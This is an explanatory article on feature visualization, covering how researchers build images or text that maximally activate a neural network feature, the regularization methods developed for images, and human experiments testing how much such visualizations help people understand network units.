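# Feature visualization by optimization: why it works for images and struggles with text

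## What a feature is and two ways to find what activates it

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what one part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks a quantity inside the network, such as the output of a single neuron, and builds an input that makes that quantity as large as possible. For an image network, this input is a picture, and a person can look at it and guess what the neuron responds to, such as fur or balls. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks work internally. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network and produces no description of what any of them does, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

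Neuroscientists had a version of the idea first. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses that experiment as the model for artificial networks, where the search is far easier because every number in the network can be inspected. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method for artificial networks and called it activation maximization, a name still in use. For text, which offers nothing to look at, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses the word "dreaming" instead.

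### Neurons, directions and latents

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one entry in such a list. To compute it, the network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, and found that activations above 5 come almost entirely from phrases to do with examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and the misspelling "exmaple". Many other prompts also activate the neuron, but below that level.

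Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description covers all four, and a researcher who saw only the citations would misunderstand what the neuron responds to.

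One suspected cause is superposition: a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, the combination is the right thing to look at, rather than the single neuron. The activations of all the neurons in a layer can be pictured as a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, the direction that weights them 0.6 and 0.8 has an activation of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is the direction with all its weight on one axis. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and get a direction whose picture is a black and white mosaic.

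There are endlessly many directions, and most are probably not worth anyone's time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for picking out promising ones. It is an auxiliary network that takes a model's activation vector $h$ and rebuilds it as a sum of learned directions:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that direction is present in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder computes each strength much as an ordinary neuron computes its activation, by applying a ReLU to a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*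 that too heavy a penalty loses information, while too light a penalty leaves the directions hard to interpret.

Each unit of this auxiliary network is called an SAE latent. Latents usually far outnumber the neurons they replace. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with as many as 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time. The best known of these latents is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on photographs of it, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

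Training is meant to give each latent one meaning, but it doesn't guarantee this. The bridge latent, for example, is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Still, when Templeton and colleagues compared random latents with random neurons, the latents were clearly easier to interpret on average. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to activate a chosen latent, treats latents as attractive targets for this reason.

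Authors use "feature" to mean different things. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "neuron", while Bricken and colleagues use it for the directions that an autoencoder learns. It is most useful to define a feature broadly, as any single number inside a network that someone wants to interpret. This includes neurons, directions and latents, as well as a network's outputs, such as the score a language model gives to "dog" as the next word. Activation maximization works the same way on all of them, as long as the number changes smoothly with the input.

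### How images and text enter a network

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide with C color channels has H × W × C values. CaffeNet, an image classifier common in the early work, takes color images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Raising or lowering any of these numbers slightly still produces an image.

Text must be split into tokens and converted to numbers before a language model can process it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or part of a word, and a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The model has a fixed vocabulary in which every token has a number. For example, the chapter *Transformers* in an earlier draft of their textbook uses the phrase "Thanks for all the", whose four tokens might have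 the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

These numbers are only labels, so token 5 is no closer in meaning to token 6 than to token 4000. The model therefore replaces each token with its row in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The first layer works on this vector, together with information about the token's position in the text.

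Looking up a token's embedding gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. The one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication keeps only the matrix row that holds the token's embedding. This matters for optimization because the multiplication, unlike the lookup, also works for values between 0 and 1.

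### The gradient with respect to the input

Suppose a toy neuron takes three pixel values as input and computes $2x_1 - x_2$, so the third has no effect. Raising the first pixel by a small amount raises the activation by twice that amount, while raising the second lowers it. The gradient of the activation with respect to the input is the list (2, −1, 0). Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as the corresponding input changes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) explains that, for a real image, the derivative for a pixel describes how to change the pixel's color to increase the neuron's activation.

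In a deep network, the gradient is different at every input because a pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image. It is therefore reliable only for a small step, after which one has to compute it again. This takes little computation because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, works backwards through the layers from the activation to the input and computes all 154,587 entries in a single pass.

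For text, backpropagation can stop at the embeddings or continue to the one-hot vectors. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains that the second is possible because the embedding lookup can be written as a matrix multiplication, which is differentiable. The resulting gradient is a grid with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry estimates how the activation would respond to a small increase in that token's weight at that position. The estimate may not hold for a whole token, and text can only change by whole tokens.

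### One task, two ways to do it

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen feature on input $x$. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

that is, the input $x^*$ on which the activation is highest. The formula has lasted well: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states it almost exactly as Erhan and colleagues did sixteen years before. The 2009 version adds one condition, that $x$ must have a fixed overall size. Without some such limit the toy neuron has no best input at all, because doubling the pixel values doubles the activation, forever. With the limit, the best input is proportional to the neuron's own weights, (2, −1, 0).

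Computing $f(x)$ requires choosing which positions to measure. A convolutional image network repeats each neuron across the picture, and most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made by maximizing the whole set of copies, called a channel, instead of a single copy. In a language model, a feature has a separate activation at every token, and Cardoso and colleagues use its activation at the last token.

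One way to do the task is to search a dataset: run the network on a large collection of real images or passages and keep those with the highest activations. The other is to construct an input. Starting from random noise, one computes the gradient, takes a small step in its direction, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the step size. This is gradient ascent, and it closely resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

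Erhan and colleagues thought that searching only the training or test data was needlessly restrictive, and in theory they were right. A dataset is a small sample of all possible inputs, so the best possible input must activate a feature at least as strongly as the best one in the dataset. Constructing an input also helps show what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a neuron's top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it is hard to tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. An input constructed from scratch contains the branch only if the branch increases the activation.

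Optimization is less reliable in practice than its theoretical guarantee suggests. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where every small change to the input lowers the activation even though very different inputs would produce a much higher one. It can also return noise with a huge activation, which is why people who make these images add constraints to keep them natural. A dataset search has neither problem, since its results are always real images or real text. Those results can also be used to check the optimizer. Cardoso and colleagues divide the activation of a constructed prompt by that of the best corpus example, and a ratio below 1 means that the optimizer missed a better input.

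### Measuring fluency

Constructed text has its own kind of noise: strings of tokens that no person would write. To penalize it, or just to report how bad it is, researchers need a number for how natural a text is, and language models supply one. For each token, take the probability that the model assigned to it given the tokens before, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 0.44 costs 0.82, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The average over the text is its mean cross-entropy:

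$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Lower cross-entropy means more fluent text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, $e^H$, so a mean cross-entropy of 4.8 gives a perplexity of $e^{4.8}$, or about 121. The uncertainty in the model's predictions at each step was roughly that of an even choice among 121 tokens. Papers report one or the other, and the difference between them is easy to misread because adding 1 to the cross-entropy multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7.

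A perplexity of 121, equivalent to a cross-entropy of about 4.8, is plausible for a very short piece of real text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, which puts 4.8 one standard deviation above the mean. They count anything below 6 as plausibly within the range of real text. Scores are high for such short slices because the model has so little context to predict from. They also depend on which model does the scoring, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

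### Where things stand

Vision researchers routinely construct images that activate a feature. *SALVE* (2025), which presents a method for editing an image network's behavior, generates images from noise for the network's SAE latents and describes the procedure in an appendix. Vision researchers also still use real images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier vision work that shows each latent's top-activating images and argues for experiments on the latent as well.

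For text, researchers rely on dataset search, which Cardoso and colleagues call the standard approach. Optimization has become more competitive since 2024. Thompson and colleagues reported consistently higher activations from their token search than from the best dataset examples, and the method of Cardoso and colleagues often beats the top corpus example as well. Computing time remains a good reason to prefer dataset search. One run of token search took about 80 seconds for a single latent of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on one data-center graphics processor. At that rate, searching the largest set of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet would take decades on the same processor, whereas one pass through a corpus can find examples for every latent.

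## How to make an image that activates a vision feature

The basic method starts with an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them along the gradient that increases a chosen feature's activation. Erhan and colleagues used this method in 2009. On larger networks, it produces noise on its own, so most research since then has focused on getting it to produce recognizable images.

### Choosing the target

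A researcher can maximize a neuron at one position in the image, a channel, an SAE latent or a whole layer. For a layer, the usual objective is the sum of the squares of its activations, which favors whatever the layer already responds to. An image classifier also has class scores to maximize. Its last layer gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

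$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Feature Visualization* reports that optimizing a class's logit produces better images than optimizing its probability. The standard explanation, according to the paper, is that the optimizer can raise the probability of a class such as hartebeest (an African antelope) just by making the image look less like the other classes, which shrinks the softmax denominator. To raise the logit, it has to add evidence of a hartebeest to the image. The paper also allows that the softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

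Maximizing logits also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image that maximizes the hartebeest logit will probably raise the impala score too, because the two animals look alike. Maximizing the probability is better for finding what separates the two classes.

### One step of gradient ascent

Erhan and colleagues started with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. After each optimization step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

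Take the toy neuron from the previous section, which computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from three pixels. If the pixels start at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80, the activation is 0.60. The gradient is (2, −1, 0), and with a step size of 0.03 the update is

$$(0.50,\ 0.40,\ 0.80) + 0.03 \times (2,\ -1,\ 0) = (0.56,\ 0.37,\ 0.80)$$

The activation is now 0.75.

An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Multiplying the new pixels by 255 gives 142.8, 94.35 and 204, which round to 143, 94 and 204. Dividing these by 255 gives 0.561, 0.369 and 0.800, and the activation is then 0.753. Rounding changed the activation by 0.003, about a fiftieth of the increase from the step.

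Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, or 0.002. A real network takes in many thousands of these errors, but they point in no particular direction, so they mostly cancel out. The optimizer can therefore treat pixels as continuous and round once at the end.

### Why the plain procedure returns noise

Erhan and colleagues worked with networks of a few layers, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They tried nine random starting images for each neuron and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. This did not hold for larger networks.

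The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image made by plain gradient ascent for the "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only colored static. Such images are full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. According to *Feature Visualization*, some of what the neuron detects appears if the optimization runs long enough, but the noise still dominates.

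One reason is that nothing in the objective favors natural images, and almost none of the possible pixel grids look like one. Another is that the gradient tends to have a checkerboard pattern. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, often skipping pixels to save computation. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all filter positions, so the gradient tends to be larger at every other pixel in each direction. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid by merging neighboring values, have a similar effect.

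*Feature Visualization* says this is an important part of the explanation but not all of it. The noise also seems related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist such changes. If so, some of the noise is real information about the network, although it doesn't help someone find out whether a neuron detects fur.

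### From 2009 to DeepDream and Distill

Most of the classic remedies date from 2015 and 2016. Several groups penalized differences between neighboring pixels, blurred the image between steps, or shifted it at random. Such constraints are called regularizers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of them to get clearer pictures, and came with software.

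The public learned of the method from a Google blog post that June, *Inceptionism* by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They reported that turning noise into an image of a banana worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighboring pixels. They also started from existing photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in them. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird looked more like one after each pass, until a detailed bird appeared. This variant became famous as DeepDream.

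Two of the three, Olah and Mordvintsev, joined Schubert to write *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill in 2017. It sorted the existing regularizers into families, added new techniques, and came with pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopted the 2017 recipe, with random rotation, scaling and cropping, because plain optimization still produced high-frequency artifacts.

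### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( f(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while a row of identical pixels has 0. For SAE latents, *SALVE* penalizes both total variation and the sum of the squared pixel values. The second penalty discourages extreme colors.

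Blurring the image slightly at each step has much the same effect. Both methods remove real detail along with noise. A row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 contains a clean edge, but it still gets a penalty of 1, while a flat row gets none. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but not across edges, reduces the problem. Some researchers blur the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently favors it over many steps.

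Random transformations attack the noise from another side. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount and computes the gradient on the altered version. A checkerboard that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, whereas an eye is still an eye. In effect, the optimizer maximizes the average activation over many slightly different views:

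$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. *Feature Visualization* shifted images by up to 16 pixels, scaled them by up to 5 percent, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

These transformations lower the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed them from the 2017 method on FlexiViT, a modern image network, the average class logit rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the images became less natural by both of their measures. They also found that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that no number of transformations was enough for the newest networks.

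### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

An image can also be written as a sum of waves. Broad waves make one side of the picture lighter than the other, and fine waves alternate from pixel to pixel. For each wave, the Fourier transform computes a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so broad waves are much stronger than fine ones.

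*Feature Visualization* applies gradient ascent to the wave coefficients $z$ instead of the pixels and multiplies each by a weight $w$ that is larger for broad waves:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The weight multiplies the change to each wave twice, once in the gradient and once when the program rebuilds the image. So if a broad wave has a weight of 10 and a fine wave has a weight of 1, an equally strong push moves the broad wave 100 times as far. A similar change of coordinates removes the correlation between the color channels.

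Changing the coordinates leaves every image reachable and the best image the same, but it changes the path of the search. With many local maxima, the path can determine where the search ends up. It is unclear whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. Images made by ordinary ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it is just slow. But changing the coordinates reduced high frequencies even with every other regularizer turned off, which suggests that it may also lead to different maxima.

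The fine waves come back on deeper networks. Fel and colleagues used the 2017 method to make images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard photograph collection, on a vision transformer. The images had much more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

Their answer, called MACO, fixes the magnitudes altogether. They computed the average magnitude $r$ of each wave over a set of natural images, and let the optimizer change only the phases $\varphi$:

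$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi})$$

In MACO, the optimizer can move the fine waves around but cannot make them stronger. This design is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase, meaning the positions of the waves. MACO needs no penalty weight and only two transformations, random crops and added noise. Fel and colleagues tested the images on other classifiers. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90 percent of MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20 percent for the 2017 method.

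MACO has become a common tool, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to picture neurons. But its constraint rules out some images that would correctly show what a feature responds to. For example, a feature for fine wire mesh responds to a strong high-frequency wave, and MACO can't produce one stronger than the average photograph contains. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum, especially when the network has learned something it shouldn't have.

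### Image generators as priors

All these methods describe natural images by a simple rule. A stricter approach is to train a second network on real images and let it do the drawing. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a realistic image. They optimized the code and left the pixels to the generator:

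$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big( f(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

The gradient passes back through the network under study, the image and the generator to the code. Changing one entry of the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way. Optimizing pixels directly often produces images of a bell pepper with pieces of pepper scattered across the frame, and smoothness penalties don't fix this. The generator helps, and many classes came out as single, whole objects. The method also clips each entry of the code to the range that real images produce, which improved the pictures substantially.

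The image might show only what the generator can produce, regardless of what the neuron responds to. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first classifier, swapped the color channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up, wrongly colored or blurry objects for the altered classes, and normal objects for the ordinary ones. So the generator alone does not determine global structure, color or sharpness.

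That is good evidence for those three properties, but the generator had other limits. It drew the faces of people and animals badly. Image quality also fell on GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are designed differently from CaffeNet, the network used to train the generator. Fel and colleagues designed MACO to work without a learned generator because it is hard to separate the generator's contribution from the network's. The same trade-off applies to text when a language model writes it.

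### Several images for one feature

Different random starts often lead to nearly the same image, even when a feature responds to several kinds of thing. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimizing a batch of images together and adding a diversity term to the objective that rewards differences between them.

For this to work, the program has to measure how alike two images are, and comparing them pixel by pixel would count the same dog shifted to the left as something new. Instead, for each image it computes a Gram matrix from the activations $a_i$ of a layer's channels, summed over all positions $p$:

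$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\, a_j(p)$$

An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same places, wherever those places are. The matrix therefore describes texture and style more than layout. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of all pairs of images $m$ and $n$:

$$C = -\sum_{m} \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{G^{(m)} \cdot G^{(n)}}{\lVert G^{(m)} \rVert\, \lVert G^{(n)} \rVert}$$

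where the program treats each matrix as one long vector.

Optimizing a diverse set of images can show what a channel detects better than optimizing a single image. For one GoogLeNet channel, a single optimized image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. A diverse set included images with no eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this guess, and they included a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur. Images optimized for another channel showed cats, foxes and cars, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

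Rewarding differences between the images can also add things that don't belong, such as stray eyes, or divide the images in unnatural ways. A person might want soccer balls in one picture and golf balls in another, but the formula doesn't require that split. An older alternative clusters the dataset images and starts one optimization from the average of each cluster. This divides the feature's range more naturally but limits it to what the dataset contains.

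### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes the biggest change in the recent work by matching the activations of reference images instead of maximizing a neuron's activation. It takes reference images, such as the image patches that activate the neuron most, and records their activations in earlier layers. It then optimizes a new image until its activations in those layers have a similar distribution.

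VITAL compares two distributions by sorting the values in each and pairing them in order, smallest with smallest. Suppose a channel for dog ears has activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.9 at four positions in a real photo, and 0.2, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 in the generated image. The two middle pairs differ by 2.6, which strongly pushes the optimizer to remove the extra ears that plain activation maximization would reward.

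Matching activations alone would also copy the background, because most photographs of animals activate grass features. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. On a ResNet50, the network assigned the intended class to 99.9 percent of VITAL's class images and 29 percent of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified 67 percent of VITAL's images, 13 percent of MACO's and 69 percent of real photographs. People also rated VITAL's images higher. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes to make an image for an inner neuron.

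VITAL makes the images much more legible, but also less independent of the top examples. Because they are built to resemble those examples, they can't do much to correct a misleading set. The relevance weighting helps only as far as the relevance estimates are accurate.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produces natural-looking images without reference images or a generator. It represents the image as a sum of layers of increasing resolution, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimizes all of them at once. Each value in a coarse layer controls a large area, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of many pixels, in which noise mostly cancels and broad shapes remain. With random shifts and added noise, the images had a spectrum like that of natural photographs, although the method does not impose one. The images were optimized to match whole descriptions, such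 as a volcanic eruption in Iceland, using CLIP to score the match. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) has since used the technique to avoid adversarial patterns.

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps, have brought back the learned generator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin by observing that every regularizer is a model of natural images in disguise. Maximizing $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as maximizing $e^{f(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, and the second factor acts as an unnormalized probability for each image. Total variation, read this way, amounts to a belief that the world is smooth. They replace that factor with a diffusion model's distribution $p(x)$ and draw samples instead of looking for a single maximum:

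$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}$$

With $\beta = 0$, this gives ordinary images. With $\beta = 1$, if one image's activation is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on it, and nudges the current image in that direction.

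Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and tuned the methods to produce comparable activations. Their method scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. This comparison somewhat favors their method, since a diffusion model makes attractive images whether or not they are faithful to the feature. They concede that a model of natural images can miss unnatural patterns that are important for the network.

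The method has also been applied to image generators. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized SAE latents of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first generated an image with the latent amplified, then started the optimization from that image. Without this starting image, the optimization still collapsed into noise for every feature they tried. They also found that SAE latents tolerated much less smoothing than single channels did.

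One of their latents produced colorful strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The top dataset images shared no object or texture, but they were all composed along the same diagonal, which would have been easy to overlook without the optimized picture. They judged the results by eye, so this example is promising but doesn't establish how often the method works.

### Reading the picture

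The kind of image to expect depends on the layer. *Feature Visualization* describes GoogLeNet's early layers as responding to edges, and later ones to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. An image of stripes may fully describe an early channel, but in a late layer it more likely means that the feature detects a texture or that the optimization failed to produce the object.

The unexpected content in an optimized image is often the most useful part. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used one network to generate images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network's training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' generator produced lawn mowers with grass under them, which suggests that the lawn mower neuron also responds to grass.

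Optimized images are also exaggerated, and a feature can respond to much milder versions of what its image shows. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts human brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the model predicted a response to the optimized images about four times as strong as its response to a natural photograph of a face. In the diffusion study, the diagonal latent reached 10.6 on its optimized image, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

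## How far the resulting images can be trusted

A clear optimized image can still suggest the wrong explanation of what a channel detects. Someone who sees fur in the image and concludes that the channel detects fur is predicting how it responds to photographs, which others can check. Researchers began checking such predictions with human subjects around 2020. Others have since deliberately built networks that produce misleading images.

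### Causes and correlations

*Feature Visualization* gives the main argument for optimizing an image instead of searching a dataset, which is that optimization separates what causes an activation from what only accompanies it. For example, if a channel responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most show whole faces, while an optimized image should leave out the snout.

Top photographs do mislead people in this way. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies SAE latents in a vision transformer. People usually interpret such a latent by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But a transformer mixes information from across the whole image, so the active patch need not contain what activated the latent. One latent seemed to respond to open mouths, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose. Han and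 colleagues discovered this by tracing activations back to the patches responsible, which shows that optimization isn't the only remedy for misleading photographs.

Regularization is the weak point of the argument. Unconstrained optimization adds only what raises the activation, but it produces noise, and every method of removing that noise puts back some of the structure of natural images. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but gives images with little connection to real use, while strong regularization gives realistic images but brings the correlations back.

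### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much feature visualizations help people predict what activates a GoogLeNet channel. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated the channel and one that barely activated it or had a strongly negative effect. They had to pick the strong one, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. As a guide, they had nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either photographs or images made with the 2017 method, including its diversity term.

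Ten people with experience of image networks did the task for 45 channels. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references, 92 percent with photographs, and close to chance with no references. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic references, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and used 80 channels. Accuracy was 72 percent with the full set of synthetic references and 91 percent with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference, it was about 65 percent for a synthetic image and 73 percent for a photograph. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants scored only slightly, and not significantly, higher on channels chosen for their clarity than on random channels, although critics had suspected that published visualizations were unusually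 clear.

So the synthetic images are informative, but less so than the photographs. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability is mainly about how networks handle natural inputs, which is reasonable. A more serious problem is that people can do the task without knowing what makes a channel respond. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a person who thinks it responds to snouts will still nearly always pick the right photograph.

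### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that people would fail if they were wrong about what a channel responds to. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who thought the channel responded to a dog's snout, when it actually responded to the eyes, would choose the copy with the eyes covered.

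The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of five main conditions. Those who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time. Common sense helped them beat chance, since always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 percent. Synthetic references raised accuracy to 67 percent. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66 or 67 percent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

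This is the most direct test of the claim that optimization reveals causes that photographs hide. The squares had a fixed size, so they could cover too much or too little of what mattered, and the test could have missed a small advantage. But people who saw the optimized images were not measurably better at identifying the causes than people who saw photographs.

### More networks and harder questions

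The early experiments used only GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units, mostly channels. About 76,000 responses passed every quality check. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network, with accuracies of around 80 percent. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still clearly more helpful. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

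Accuracy fell sharply when the questions became slightly harder. The original test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested photographs from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with synthetic references, and it also dropped considerably with reference photographs. People had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme inputs, but not the full range of what it responds to.

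Even the higher scores were partly an artifact of the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the task but replaced the most activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 percent. They scored 60 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, probably because the least activating photographs still helped them rule out the wrong answer. The ResNet had looked easier to interpret in 2023, with 83 percent against the transformer's 80, but its score was only 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's was more than 26 points above its own.

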